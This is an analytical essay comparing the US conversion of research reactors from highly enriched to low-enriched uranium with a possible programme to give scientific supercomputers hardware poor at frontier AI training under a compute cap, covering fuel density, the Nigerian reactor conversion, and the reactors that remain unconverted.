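# Converting research reactors from highly enriched uranium as a model for scientific computing under limits on AI chips

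## Research reactors, supercomputers and the comparison between them

A research reactor is a nuclear reactor used to produce neutrons rather than electricity. Universities, national laboratories and medical suppliers use the neutrons to run experiments, test materials and produce radioactive isotopes. Many of these reactors ran on uranium that could also be used to make a bomb. Since 1978, a US-led programme has been converting them to fuel unsuitable for bombs while trying to keep them useful for research.

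Scientific supercomputers could eventually need a similar conversion. More than half of the 500 machines on the main international ranking contain accelerator chips, and companies buy many of the same chips to train AI. If governments agreed to limit these chips, the limit would affect laboratories as well as companies. One solution would be to give laboratories hardware that is good for science but poor for training the largest AI models, much as the reactors were given different fuel.

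### What research reactors do and what fuels them

Inside a reactor, uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, which split further nuclei. A research reactor supplies its users with the neutrons that the chain reaction can spare. Users judge it mainly by its neutron flux, the number of neutrons that cross a unit area each second. The first reactor, in 1942, produced at most 200 watts. Within 20 years, the average flux had risen nearly a billionfold, according to the US National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). It reached about 10<sup>15</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second in the mid-1960s and has hardly risen since, because a more intense core needs more cooling than engineers can supply.

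Any working reactor will do for teaching students. Medical isotopes decay within hours or days, so suppliers need a flux of around 10<sup>14</sup> to make enough of them quickly. In 2016 only two reactors, one in Tennessee and one in Russia, were producing californium-252, an isotope that helps to start up power reactors. Engineers can learn in three years how a material will behave after 60 years in a power plant, if the test reactor's flux is 20 times as high. Physicists also direct beams of neutrons out of the core to see inside objects and locate the atoms in a material, and thinner samples require more neutrons. The National Academies found no other source of neutrons that could do all of this work.

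Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the fissile isotope that keeps the chain reaction going. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 and the industrial process that raises it. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more uranium-235, and low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent. Power plant fuel typically contains about 4 percent. HEU for research reactors typically contains 93 percent, the same as US nuclear weapons, according to the Scientific American opinion article *U.S. Plan to Put Weapons-Grade Uranium in a Civilian Reactor Is Dangerous*. More highly enriched fuel allows a smaller core, which concentrates the neutrons.

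Highly enriched uranium (HEU) can also be used to make a bomb. About 50 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90 percent form a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction in a bare sphere, and that is enough for the simplest weapon design. In 2015, civilian stocks of HEU were slightly more than 60 tons, and military stocks were about 20 times as large. The National Academies nonetheless judged the danger by how vulnerable a single bomb's worth is, and civilian sites are often less well protected than military ones. *Reactor conversions need time, not more money* (Physics Today, 2016) noted that university reactors in particular are lightly guarded compared with weapons facilities.

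In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered its scientists to extract HEU from the fuel of its French- and Russian-supplied research reactors, although that fuel was under international safeguards. Coalition bombing hampered the work. Had the work succeeded, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimated that Iraq would have obtained about 25 kilograms, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991, according to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*.

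A government worried about HEU fuel can guard it or get rid of it. The National Academies preferred getting rid of it, because security "is by definition impermanent and potentially imperfect". The main way to do this without closing the reactor is conversion, in which the operator replaces the HEU fuel with LEU fuel, mostly enriched to just under 20 percent. Some risk remains, since anyone with an enrichment plant can enrich LEU further.

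In 1955 the United States began offering foreign countries research reactors with 20 percent fuel. From 1958 it also exported HEU, mainly to improve the reactors' performance. The conversion programme reversed the decision to export HEU. It started in 1978 as the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors (RERTR) programme and continues within the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). By the RERTR Program's count, more than 70 reactors have converted.

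Conversion is difficult to engineer because fuel enriched to 19.75 percent holds roughly a fifth as much uranium-235 per gram of uranium as fuel enriched to 93 percent, so nearly five times as much uranium has to fit into the same space. Fuel designers therefore work to raise the uranium density, the grams of uranium per cubic centimetre of fuel. Denser LEU fuels were good enough for many reactors. High-performance research reactors are those with cores so compact, and neutron output so intense, that no LEU fuel qualified so far can maintain their performance.

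### What supercomputers do and which chips they use

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors that work on one job and exchange data through fast links, the interconnect. Scientists use it mostly for simulation. To forecast a climate, for example, they divide the atmosphere and oceans into small cells, compute from the laws of physics how each cell changes over a few minutes, and repeat the step for decades of simulated time. Each cell depends on its neighbours, so the processors have to exchange data constantly. The same approach serves for exploding stars, new alloys and nuclear weapons. (El Capitan, the fastest American machine, belongs to the NNSA, the agency that also runs the reactor conversion programme.)

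An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, usually with high-bandwidth memory beside the processor and fast links to other chips. Most descend from graphics processors (GPUs). Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs, and nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, such as multiplications, that it uses. Frontier training means runs of the size developers use for the most capable general models of the day.

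Many simulations need more precise arithmetic than most AI training does. They need double precision (FP64), which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over millions of steps. Low precision, meaning 16 bits or fewer and perhaps three significant digits, is enough for most AI training because it proceeds by many small, noisy corrections. A chip designer can fit far more low-precision units than double-precision units into the same area of silicon, so they have to choose how much of each to build.

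TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the June edition of the supercomputer ranking, shows the results of that choice. The ranking uses a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, while a companion benchmark lets machines do much of the calculation at lower precision and then recover full accuracy mathematically. LineShine, the Chinese system in first place, ran 3.6 times as fast on the companion benchmark as on the main one. A machine that the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 accelerators ran 24.4 times as fast. LineShine is therefore about 16 times as fast as the SoftBank machine in 64-bit arithmetic, but only 2.4 times as fast when lower precision is allowed. LineShine uses only conventional processors and no GPUs, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026).

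LineShine is an exception among the leaders. In June, 276 of the 500 ranked systems used accelerators, 107 of them from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. JUPITER, Europe's fastest machine, stands in a German research centre and runs on Hopper chips. Microsoft built Eagle, two places below it, from H100s for its commercial cloud. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux, which the US Department of Energy is developing with the chip company AMD, entered the November list at number 14 with AMD's MI355X accelerators. Science also competes with AI companies for hardware. Only 27 systems were new in November, by far the fewest on record, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the drop to AI data centres taking up new hardware.

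### Why a compute cap would reach scientific machines

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI chips that anyone makes or holds, on the size of chip clusters, or on the size of training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute caps among its enforcement options and suggests physical limits on the links between chips as one way to implement them.

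A cap on chips or clusters would count an H100 in a climate centre the same as one in an AI company. A cap on training runs would leave simulations legal, but somebody would still have to verify that a laboratory's accelerators were running only simulations. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exclude "non-AI compute" from any controls. That would plausibly exempt LineShine, but it is unclear whether it would exempt JUPITER, whose owners do science on chips that are very well suited to AI.

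### The argument in steps

The case for treating the computers like the reactors runs as follows.

1. A civilian activity depends on an input that is dangerous in another use. Research reactors ran on HEU, which can make a bomb, and many supercomputers run on accelerators, which can do frontier training.
2. The civilian users want something else from the input. Reactor users want neutrons, and computing centres want simulation results.
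3. A substitute can deliver what those users want and serves the dangerous use badly. LEU fuel does this for most reactors. For computers the candidate is hardware with strong double precision and weak low-precision arithmetic, or with a slow interconnect.
4. A programme can therefore swap the input for the substitute, site by site, and the civilian work goes on.

| Part of the argument | Research reactors | Scientific computing |
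|---|---|---|
| Dangerous input | HEU | AI accelerators |
| What the users want | Neutrons | Simulation results |
| Substitute | LEU | Hardware poor at frontier training |
| Who has to change | Reactor operators | Computing centres |

The steps describe what happened with research reactors, except that step 3 does not hold for the high-performance ones. For computers, every step after the first is an inference. Converting them would mean replacing AI accelerators with hardware that is poor at training frontier models, and no programme has tried that.

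Supercomputers differ from research reactors in two ways. Conversion replaced a reactor's fuel but kept the reactor, whereas converting a modern supercomputer would mean replacing its accelerators, which make up much of its value. Supercomputers are also easier to misuse. To get weapons material from a reactor, Iraq had to remove the fuel and process it chemically. A computing centre would only have to run a different program, and could return to climate models afterwards with its chips intact. This makes it harder to leave the existing hardware in place safely, which favours conversion, but it also means that any substitute must be designed to be poor at AI training, not just used for other work.

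### Where the comparison stands in the literature

No one seems to have worked out the comparison with reactor conversion. The closest work is an appendix in which Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment. Ore becomes yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which enrichment turns into LEU or HEU. Similarly, raw materials become chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Some steps in chip production depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

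They match the two fields differently from the table, comparing a single chip in use to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained model then corresponds to HEU, and a university with a large accelerator cluster resembles one that owns an enrichment plant and uses it for something harmless. The table's matching suits the question of what a laboratory should be allowed to hold, but theirs describes more accurately what the hardware can do, because a cluster can train one model after another, whereas a stock of HEU runs out.

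Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Trained models have a wider range of uses than enriched uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so border officials and inspectors cannot detect them as they do nuclear material. A leaked model also has no clear nuclear parallel, because a moderately skilled person can run it without the hardware that trained it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, goes further and argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and that computing power is only the closest analogue.

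The wider literature has concentrated on treaties, institutions and strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Baruch Plan (the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control), but does not discuss reactor conversion. The closest work in the review, Hickey's study of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, concludes that verification will depend on making permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to tell apart. Giving scientists substitute hardware would be one way to do that.

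Hatz also answers the objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. She finds three uses for the analogy that do not require close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a new situation and how it differs from the old one. It can show what will not work, and for this purpose the mismatches between the two technologies are what matter. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because governments once took equally bold ones seriously. The reactor comparison can be useful in all three ways even if step 3 fails for computers, but it would have to hold at every step to serve as a template for policy.

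### Four positions

Supporters of conversion would move scientific centres to hardware that runs simulations well but trains frontier models badly, much as some research reactors have moved to low-enriched uranium. Sceptics expect the most valuable machines to be the hardest to convert, as the high-performance reactors have been, and would not make a compute cap depend on conversion. Others would leave the accelerators in the laboratories and rely on guards, inspections and monitoring, an approach similar to one in the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues. The last group rejects step 2 because scientists now train and run AI models as part of their research, so they need the AI hardware itself.

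## The case for conversion

The case for conversion rests mainly on the record of research reactors. Argonne National Laboratory has led the technical work since 1978. Its engineers and the US agencies that fund them argue that dozens of reactors have stopped using bomb-usable fuel and continued producing neutrons for science. If they are right, a civilian activity can survive the loss of its dangerous input, as scientific computing would have to under limits on AI chips.

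### The promise of 1978

The United States spread research reactors abroad through Atoms for Peace, its programme of civilian nuclear cooperation. One was Venezuela's RV-1, built in the 1960s, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Most of the world's research reactors date from the 1960s and 1970s and relied on technology that needed HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. Once scientists had arranged their beams and experiments around a compact HEU core, the operator could not return to the 20 percent enriched fuel used in the first exports without losing neutrons. In *Using Low-Enriched Uranium in Research Reactors*, Travelli (1994) counted about 313 research reactors in 67 countries, nearly half of which used HEU in their fuel or in the samples they irradiated.

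In 1978 the US Department of Energy put Argonne in charge of developing LEU fuels that could replace HEU. The programme promised that the new fuels would carry no significant penalty for experiments, cost or safety. Two years later the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation set out similar criteria. It said that safety margins and fuel reliability should be no lower than before, and that any loss of performance, such as lower flux per unit of reactor power, or rise in operating costs should be marginal at most.

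The programme turned the promise into three requirements for a new fuel assembly, the bundle of plates that goes into the core as one unit. It must have survived irradiation tests well enough for a regulator to license it. It must be available from a commercial manufacturer. It must suit the particular reactor, meaning it lasts about as long as the HEU assembly, meets the safety criteria and lets the reactor do its job at a similar cost. The National Academies considered this concern for performance necessary to win the support of operators and users, but it also slowed the programme because operators could put off converting a reactor until it had a suitable fuel.

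Soviet engineers had the same worry about their own exports. When Argonne staff visited Moscow in March 1993, they learned that a Russian institute had also been working since 1978 to lower the enrichment of research reactor fuel. The institute had developed and demonstrated fuel with 36 percent enrichment, but its work on fuel below 20 percent had stopped in 1988. The two sides agreed in July 1993 to work together, which made it possible to convert reactors the Soviet Union had supplied.

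### Packing more uranium into the same plate

Most research reactor fuel consists of metal plates, 1 to 2 millimetres thick, with water flowing between them. Each plate has two outer layers of aluminium and an inner layer, which engineers call the meat, that contains the uranium. In most of these fuels the meat is a compressed mixture of aluminium powder and a powdered uranium compound. About 20 plates typically make an assembly, and about 30 assemblies make a core.

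A core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 to start the chain reaction and to keep it going until the next refuelling. When enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 percent, the operator needs at least 93 / 19.75, or 4.7, times as much uranium to keep that amount. In practice the figure is higher, and the National Academies multiply it by a penalty factor that ranges from 1.2 to 2.0, depending on the reactor:

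LEU needed = HEU replaced × 4.7 × penalty factor

One kilogram of HEU is replaced by 5.6 to 9.4 kilograms of LEU. Much of the penalty comes from uranium-238, which makes up about 80 percent of LEU and absorbs neutrons that could otherwise sustain the chain reaction. Other elements in the fuel can absorb neutrons too. If the operator also raises the reactor's power after conversion, the core uses up uranium-235 faster and needs more of it to last as long.

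All this uranium has to fit into a core of the same size, because beam tubes and experiments sit at fixed positions around it. Engineers also prefer to keep the water channels the same width, so that the existing safety calculations about cooling stay valid. Thomas Hanlon, a nuclear engineer quoted by World Nuclear News, compared the task to making an equally strong espresso in the same container with fewer grains of coffee.

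The remaining option is to change the meat. Designers can make it thicker, but the plate must still shed its heat into the water. They can also fill more of it with uranium particles, up to a practical manufacturing limit of 50 to 55 percent of the volume, or choose a compound that holds more uranium. Argonne and its partners tried to increase both the share of particles and the uranium in each particle. Travelli gives the densities they reached, in grams of uranium per cubic centimetre of meat.

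| Fuel | Highest density in use with HEU in 1978 | Highest density qualified for LEU by 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium aluminide | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Uranium oxide | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Uranium-zirconium hydride | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Uranium silicide | – | 4.8 |

The hydride is the fuel of TRIGA reactors, a common American design that uses rods instead of plates. Its uranium density rose by a factor of 7.4, enough to meet the required factor of 4.7 and offset most of the likely penalties. The aluminide and oxide improved by much less. Work on the oxide began in 1979 jointly with Argentina, and by 1994 Argonne had collected all the data needed to qualify the aluminide, the oxide and the hydride. The most useful new plate fuel was the silicide, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved in July 1988.

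With the lowest penalty factor, an LEU fuel needs about 5.6 times (4.7 × 1.2) the uranium density of the HEU fuel it replaces. Silicide at 4.8 grams per cubic centimeter can therefore replace HEU fuel of up to about 0.85 grams in a plate of unchanged dimensions. Replacing HEU fuel at 1.7 grams, the top of the range, would take about 9.6 grams in the same plate, twice what silicide offers. Reactors with fuel between those two HEU densities could convert only if their designers also found room for more fuel meat.

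Argonne also tested a related silicide that contained more uranium. It reached 6.1 grams in small test plates but lost its crystal structure under irradiation, and the programme judged it unsafe beyond the limits already tested. Money for fuel development ran out at the end of 1989, which left 4.8 grams as the highest qualified density. Operators of reactors that needed denser fuel have been waiting for uranium-molybdenum fuels.

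Travelli nonetheless estimated that the qualified fuels made conversion technically feasible for about 90 percent of the Western-supplied reactors that had used HEU in 1978. This is probably the most important number in the case for conversion. Engineers had found these substitutes within 16 years, using a fairly simple idea. The figure counts reactors, though, not how much HEU each of them used.

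The fuels were also for sale. By 1994 companies in Argentina, Canada, Denmark, France and the United States were making them, and companies in five more countries were preparing to. Argonne had worked with all the main manufacturers from the start so that the new fuels would suit their existing methods and not change the competition between them. Argentina built its own production line and converted its RA-3 reactor in 1990.

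### The steps of one conversion

Once a suitable fuel exists, an operator still has a good deal to do. The National Academies list nine steps.

1. Decision makers and the operator negotiate, and the government decides to consider conversion.
2. Engineers study whether it is feasible.
3. The responsible authority makes an official decision to convert.
4. Engineers complete detailed analyses of operation and safety for the licence.
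5. The regulator reviews them.
6. The operator answers the regulator's questions.
7. The regulator grants the licence.
8. A manufacturer makes the fuel, which the operator orders while the licensing is still under way.
9. The operator loads the new fuel.

Conversion generally takes less than nine years, not counting the time to develop a new fuel. In the feasibility study, engineers check whether the promise of 1978 holds for a particular reactor. They model the old core and the proposed one, and compare the flux where users put their experiments. Argonne wrote or adapted computer codes for these studies and checked them against measurements from two reactors that tested full LEU cores, one at the University of Michigan and one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. By 1994 it had carried out joint studies on about 28 reactors in 17 countries.

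Loading the LEU fuel can itself take years, because many operators replace only a few assemblies at each refuelling and want to use up the HEU they have paid for. The US programme counts a reactor as converted when the first LEU assembly enters the core, so its list has included reactors that still contained HEU.

### Nigeria's reactor before and after

The Nigerian reactor NIRR-1 completed the conversion, and its operators published figures from before and after. It stands at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria and has run since 2004. China designed and supplied it as one of a series of miniature reactors, each with a power of about 30 kilowatts and about one kilogram of HEU. Scientists use it mainly for neutron activation analysis, in which they irradiate a sample and identify its elements from the gamma rays it then gives off.

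The IAEA started a joint study of converting these miniature reactors in 2006. *Status Report of Activities for the Core Conversion of Nigeria MNSR* (Jonah, 2014) reported that the technical analysis was largely done but that problems within the Nigerian centre had stalled the project. Nigeria then signed a contract with Argonne in November 2015 and formally asked the IAEA for help in January 2016 (Ahmed and Jonah, 2018, *Conversion of Nigeria's MNSR And Lessons Learned From Operator Perspective*). China made the fuel, and Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States also supported the project (IAEA, *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel*). The new core was installed at the start of November 2018 and reached full power in early December (Morman and Puig, 2019, *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel*). This was less than three years after the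 formal request, but 12 years after the first studies.

The engineers replaced 347 fuel pins of 90 percent enriched uranium-aluminium alloy with 335 pins of 13 percent enriched uranium oxide. The core kept its height and diameter of 23 centimetres. Its uranium-235 rose from 1.01 to 1.36 kilograms, and its total uranium from about 1.1 to about 10.4 kilograms. These figures fit the general formula well. The enrichment ratio is 90 / 13, or 6.9, and the 35 percent increase in uranium-235 corresponds to a penalty factor of 1.35.

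Before the conversion, Jonah calculated the flux of slow neutrons at the inner irradiation sites, where most activation analysis is done. It came to 1.16 × 10<sup>12</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second for the HEU core and 1.04 × 10<sup>12</sup> for the LEU core, a loss of 10 percent. At the outer sites the loss was 6 percent, and the flux of faster neutrons hardly changed. He proposed raising the reactor's power from 31 to 34 kilowatts to keep the flux at its design level. The operators did so and also fitted a slightly thicker control rod, but the control and support systems did not need to change.

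In *Implication of Conversion of MNSR from HEU to LEU on Neutron Flux*, Anas, Jonah and colleagues (2023) measured the ratio of slow neutrons to faster ones after the conversion. They irradiated thin foils of gold, zinc and zirconium, some bare and some inside a box of cadmium, which stops slow neutrons, and calculated the ratio from the difference between the two sets. The ratio was 19.7 at an inner site, compared with 19.2 for the HEU core, and 48.6 at an outer site, compared with 48.3. Both differences are smaller than the measurement errors. The foils did not show the slight shift towards faster neutrons that Jonah's calculations had predicted. Anas and colleagues concluded that conversion had little or no effect on the reactor's usefulness for activation analysis.

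This is good evidence that the users have the same kind of neutrons as before. The published ratios do not directly show how many neutrons the users have, so the claim that the extra three kilowatts made up for the loss still depends on the calculation. NIRR-1 was also an easy case. Its core lasts for the life of the reactor and uses up less than 1 percent of its fuel, so the new fuel is not exposed to the damage it would suffer in a powerful reactor.

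### What happened to the experiments

Few studies seem to have followed users after a conversion to see whether they ran as many experiments or published as much. Supporters instead argue that experiments should work as before if the neutron flux and the mix of neutron energies stay close to what they were.

Conversion normally reduces flux per unit of power. In *U.S. High Performance Research Reactor Conversion Program*, Wilson, Bergeron and colleagues estimate the loss at about 15 percent for the most powerful American reactors before any countermeasures, and describe three ways to make up for it. An operator can raise the power, as Nigeria did, if the cooling system has spare capacity. Where users care about the total dose of neutrons, as isotope producers do, the reactor can run for more days. A reactor that supplies beams can improve its instruments so that scientists get more out of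 each neutron, which is often cheaper and less risky than changing the core. As this last option shows, the promise of 1978 meant in practice that Argonne tried to protect what users could do with a reactor and was free to change almost everything else.

The early conversions also included large reactors. Travelli's list of 24 runs from an American reactor of 0.1 watts to Canada's NRU, at 125 megawatts. It includes the French OSIRIS reactor, at 70 megawatts, and reactors in Japan and Sweden of 50 megawatts each. He adds that all eight research reactors whose construction had begun since 1980 used LEU. Designing a core for LEU from the start avoids most of the difficulty of fitting it into a core designed for another fuel, although export policy may also have influenced the designers' choice.

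Conversion can also expand what a facility can do. At Kyoto University, engineers converted the last two cores of a critical assembly, a very low-power reactor for physics experiments and training. According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), the new uranium-molybdenum fuel maintains performance and allows a wider range of experiments. The work took a decade, and the facility had been shut since 2021. In December 2025 it still needed the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

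### How many reactors converted and how many closed

US officials usually report a single total for reactors that no longer use HEU, whether they converted or closed. Assessing whether science survives requires counting the two groups separately, because research at a reactor ends when it closes.

| Date | Converted | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 24 | not counted | 24 |
| July 2004 | 39 | not counted | 39 |
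| 2017 | 69 | 26 | 95 |
| 2019 | 71 | 28 | 99 |
| September 2025 | not given separately | not given separately | 111 |

The figures for 1994 and 2004 include reactors that were still partway through conversion. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, compares the 39 reactors with the 105 that the programme meant to convert. The 2017 figures come from Wilson and colleagues, and the 2019 figures from Morman and Puig. The newest total, 111, comes from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and includes plants that produce medical isotopes. When the total was 109, five were isotope plants, according to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, so about 106 of the 111 are probably reactors.

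In 2019, 28 percent of the exits from HEU were closures. The share had been rising. According to yearly figures from the National Academies, the programme recorded 18 conversions and 6 closures between 2004 and 2008, and 9 conversions and 17 closures between 2009 and 2014. By then, many of the reactors that could use the available fuels had already converted. The closures also include two reactors from the Russian icebreaker *Rossiya*, which never had outside scientists as users.

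The National Academies found that the conversion programme caused very few of the reactor closures. Most of the closed reactors were obsolete, had no mission left or cost too much to run, and in some cases computer simulation had replaced their experiments. Supporters of conversion still cannot count these reactors as successes for science. The best count of reactors that changed fuel and had the chance to keep operating is 71 as of 2019, plus an unknown number since.

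The IAEA counted 72 reactors that still ran on HEU, compared with those 71. The programme's target list had grown from 105 reactors in 2004 to 200 in 2014, partly because officials added defence-related reactors. The record supports, with some confidence, the limited claim that conversion worked where a suitable fuel existed and the owner agreed. These conversions took place in dozens of countries and involved very different reactors.

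Argonne estimated in 2004 that the 39 converted reactors had used over 240 kilograms of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons. The remaining 66 were still using over 800 kilograms a year. The programme had therefore converted 37 percent of the reactors on its list but eliminated only about 23 percent of the list's total yearly HEU use.

### Taking back the old fuel

Loading LEU does not remove the HEU already on site. The University of Michigan's Ford reactor, the programme's first demonstration, received its first LEU in 1981, but its used HEU fuel stayed in Michigan until October 1987. The National Academies concluded that the danger from that fuel had hardly changed for almost six years, although the official count of HEU reactors had gone down by one.

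For years the United States accepted used fuel from foreign reactors for reprocessing, but it stopped in late 1988. This left operators without an established way to dispose of the fuel, and Travelli warned that stocks of HEU could pile up around the world. A new return programme began in 1996. It removed the danger and solved the operators' waste problem, which gave them a reason to convert. By the end of 2014, 1,264 kilograms of HEU had gone back to the United States and 2,121 kilograms to Russia. A third effort, for material that neither scheme covered, had removed 1,825 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. By December 2018 the US government had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 6,725 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, according to NNSA (2018).

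Removing the old fuel can go quickly when the parties plan it as part of the conversion. Nigeria's old core left for China by cargo plane in early December 2018, about a month after workers had taken it out of the reactor. In Venezuela, by contrast, the RV-1 reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but its last 13.5 kilograms of uranium stayed there until 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). Once the two governments and the IAEA agreed to act, the removal took months.

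HEU can also be diluted on site instead of being shipped home. The Department of Energy plans to send a mobile plant to Norway in fiscal year 2027 to dilute that country's remaining HEU.

### A matching programme for computers

Any outline of a conversion programme for scientific computers is an inference from the reactor record. Such a programme would probably have six parts.

Officials would begin with a list of machines, recording the number and type of accelerators in each and how they are linked. The TOP500 ranking would be a useful start, although owners submit their systems voluntarily and some large clusters never appear on it. The list need not be complete at first, since the list of reactors nearly doubled in ten years while conversions went on.

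They would then sort the machines by what their users need, which a feasibility study establishes for a reactor. A computing centre's records show which programs ran and for how long, and tests can measure how much each would slow down on other hardware. A centre that spends most of its hours on double-precision simulations would be an early candidate. Centres that mostly train AI models would be ruled out, because any hardware that served their users well would also be good at the work the compute cap is meant to prevent.

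The third task is to develop the substitutes, and the reactor programme's rules apply fairly directly. A chip would have to pass tests on real scientific programs, be on sale from a commercial manufacturer and suit the particular centre. Performance could be measured in simulation results per unit of electricity instead of flux per unit of power, with no more than a marginal loss allowed. A centre could also make up some losses as Nigeria did. If each new chip were 10 percent slower, the centre could install 11 percent more of them, provided it had the electricity and the software could use them. One volunteer centre could go first, as the Ford reactor did, and publish its results before anyone asked the others to follow. The substitute would also have to be demonstrably poor at frontier training, and whether such hardware can exist is a separate question.

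Centres would convert when they were due for a new machine anyway, so they would pay only the difference in price between two new machines. NIRR-1's first core could have lasted for the life of the reactor, which made replacing it an extra expense, but a supercomputer is usually out of date within several years. The simplest rule would apply to new purchases first, much as LEU became normal for new reactors while the old ones were still converting. Users of a converted reactor could carry on with their old experiments, but many scientific programs contain years of work on making them run well on a particular kind of chip, and rewriting them would be a further cost.

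Once a centre has its new machine, somebody has to take back the old chips. The Ford reactor is a warning against counting a centre as converted on the day the new machine starts up, because the old accelerators could be sold to another owner and go straight into a training cluster. The National Academies advised the reactor programme to report completed removals, conversions in progress and closures separately. A computing programme could do the same and count chips destroyed or moved to a monitored site. A trade-in payment could give centres the kind of incentive that fuel disposal gave reactor operators. Chips should be much easier to dispose of than reactor fuel, because they are not radioactive and can be shredded.

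The last centres to convert would be those with no adequate substitute for their accelerators, which they would keep under guard while engineers worked on one. The reactor programme made similar exceptions, and some have lasted for decades. Belgium's nuclear research centre did not submit a safety assessment for running its BR2 reactor on lower-enriched fuel until 2026 (gHale, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, 2026). The conversion of Germany's FRM II reached the stage of first test fuel plates, made with depleted uranium, in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion*, 2026). If the largest scientific computers were the exceptions, a programme could convert most of the centres on its list and still leave most of the accelerators in place.

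## The case against counting on conversion

Sceptics point to the reactors that have not been converted. Most converted reactors could use fuels that engineers had already developed. The most powerful reactors, which do work that few others can, have mostly kept using HEU. Much of the evidence comes from a 2016 National Academies study, whose committee wanted conversion to continue but wrote that most of the "easy" conversions were already complete or in progress. A compute cap that depended on converting scientific machines could likewise leave the most powerful ones unconverted.

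### Seven reactors that use most of the fuel

In 2016 the National Academies listed 74 civilian reactors that used HEU or planned to. Seven of them used 80 percent of the HEU that research reactors consumed each year. The Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) in Idaho used about 120 kilograms a year and the High Flux Isotope Reactor (HFIR) in Tennessee about 80. Russia's MIR.M1 used 62, the RHF in Grenoble 55, FRM II in Munich 38, Belgium's BR2 29 and the University of Missouri's reactor 24. Together the seven used 408 kilograms a year, about eight times the critical mass of weapons-grade uranium. At least five of them had not converted by late 2026.

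Some of these reactors are very hard to replace. ATR tests materials for other reactors, and the RHF supplies neutron beams to visiting scientists. The two reactors that made californium-252 in 2016, HFIR and Russia's SM-3, run on HEU, and the committee concluded that SM-3 could not switch to LEU without losing performance.

Eight of the 74 reactors were in the United States. They were ATR, HFIR, the Missouri reactor, a low-power companion to ATR, a reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a second test reactor in Idaho called TREAT, and a small General Electric reactor in California. Only the General Electric reactor could have converted with an existing fuel, but a legal dispute between the company and the Department of Energy had prevented them from even discussing conversion.

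Yearly consumption is an imperfect measure of the danger. Critical assemblies consume almost no fuel, but some hold hundreds or even thousands of kilograms of HEU. This fuel is only lightly irradiated, so it lacks the intense radioactivity that makes heavily used fuel hard to steal. Converting the seven largest consumers would leave these stocks in place.

### Why powerful cores need a denser fuel

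As in the earlier conversions, the extra uranium has to fit into a core of the same size. High-performance reactors need even denser fuel because their cores are so compact.

In the late 1990s engineers estimated that most of these reactors would need LEU fuel with 6.5 to 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Silicide, the best fuel they had, was qualified only to 4.8 grams. To reach 6.5, silicide particles would have to fill 60 percent of the fuel layer, more than manufacturers can reliably roll into a plate. Later calculations raised the requirement to at least 9 grams for most of the American reactors.

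Uranium metal is much denser than its compounds, but only one of its crystal structures is stable under irradiation. Adding molybdenum keeps the metal in that structure. Molybdenum also absorbs about ten times as many slow neutrons as aluminium, so designers use as little as they can, usually 7 to 10 percent by weight. Engineers can put this alloy into a plate in two ways.

In dispersed fuel, the manufacturer mixes small particles of the alloy into aluminium, much as it does with silicide. It can vary the amount of uranium from plate to plate by changing the share of particles. Because the particles can fill only about half of the meat, the density cannot go much above 8.5 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

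Monolithic fuel replaces the mixture with a solid foil of the alloy, which has a uranium density of up to 15.9 grams per cubic centimeter. The choice of alloy fixes the density, so designers adjust the amount of uranium by changing the foil's thickness. A foil about half as thick as a dispersed fuel layer holds the same amount of uranium.

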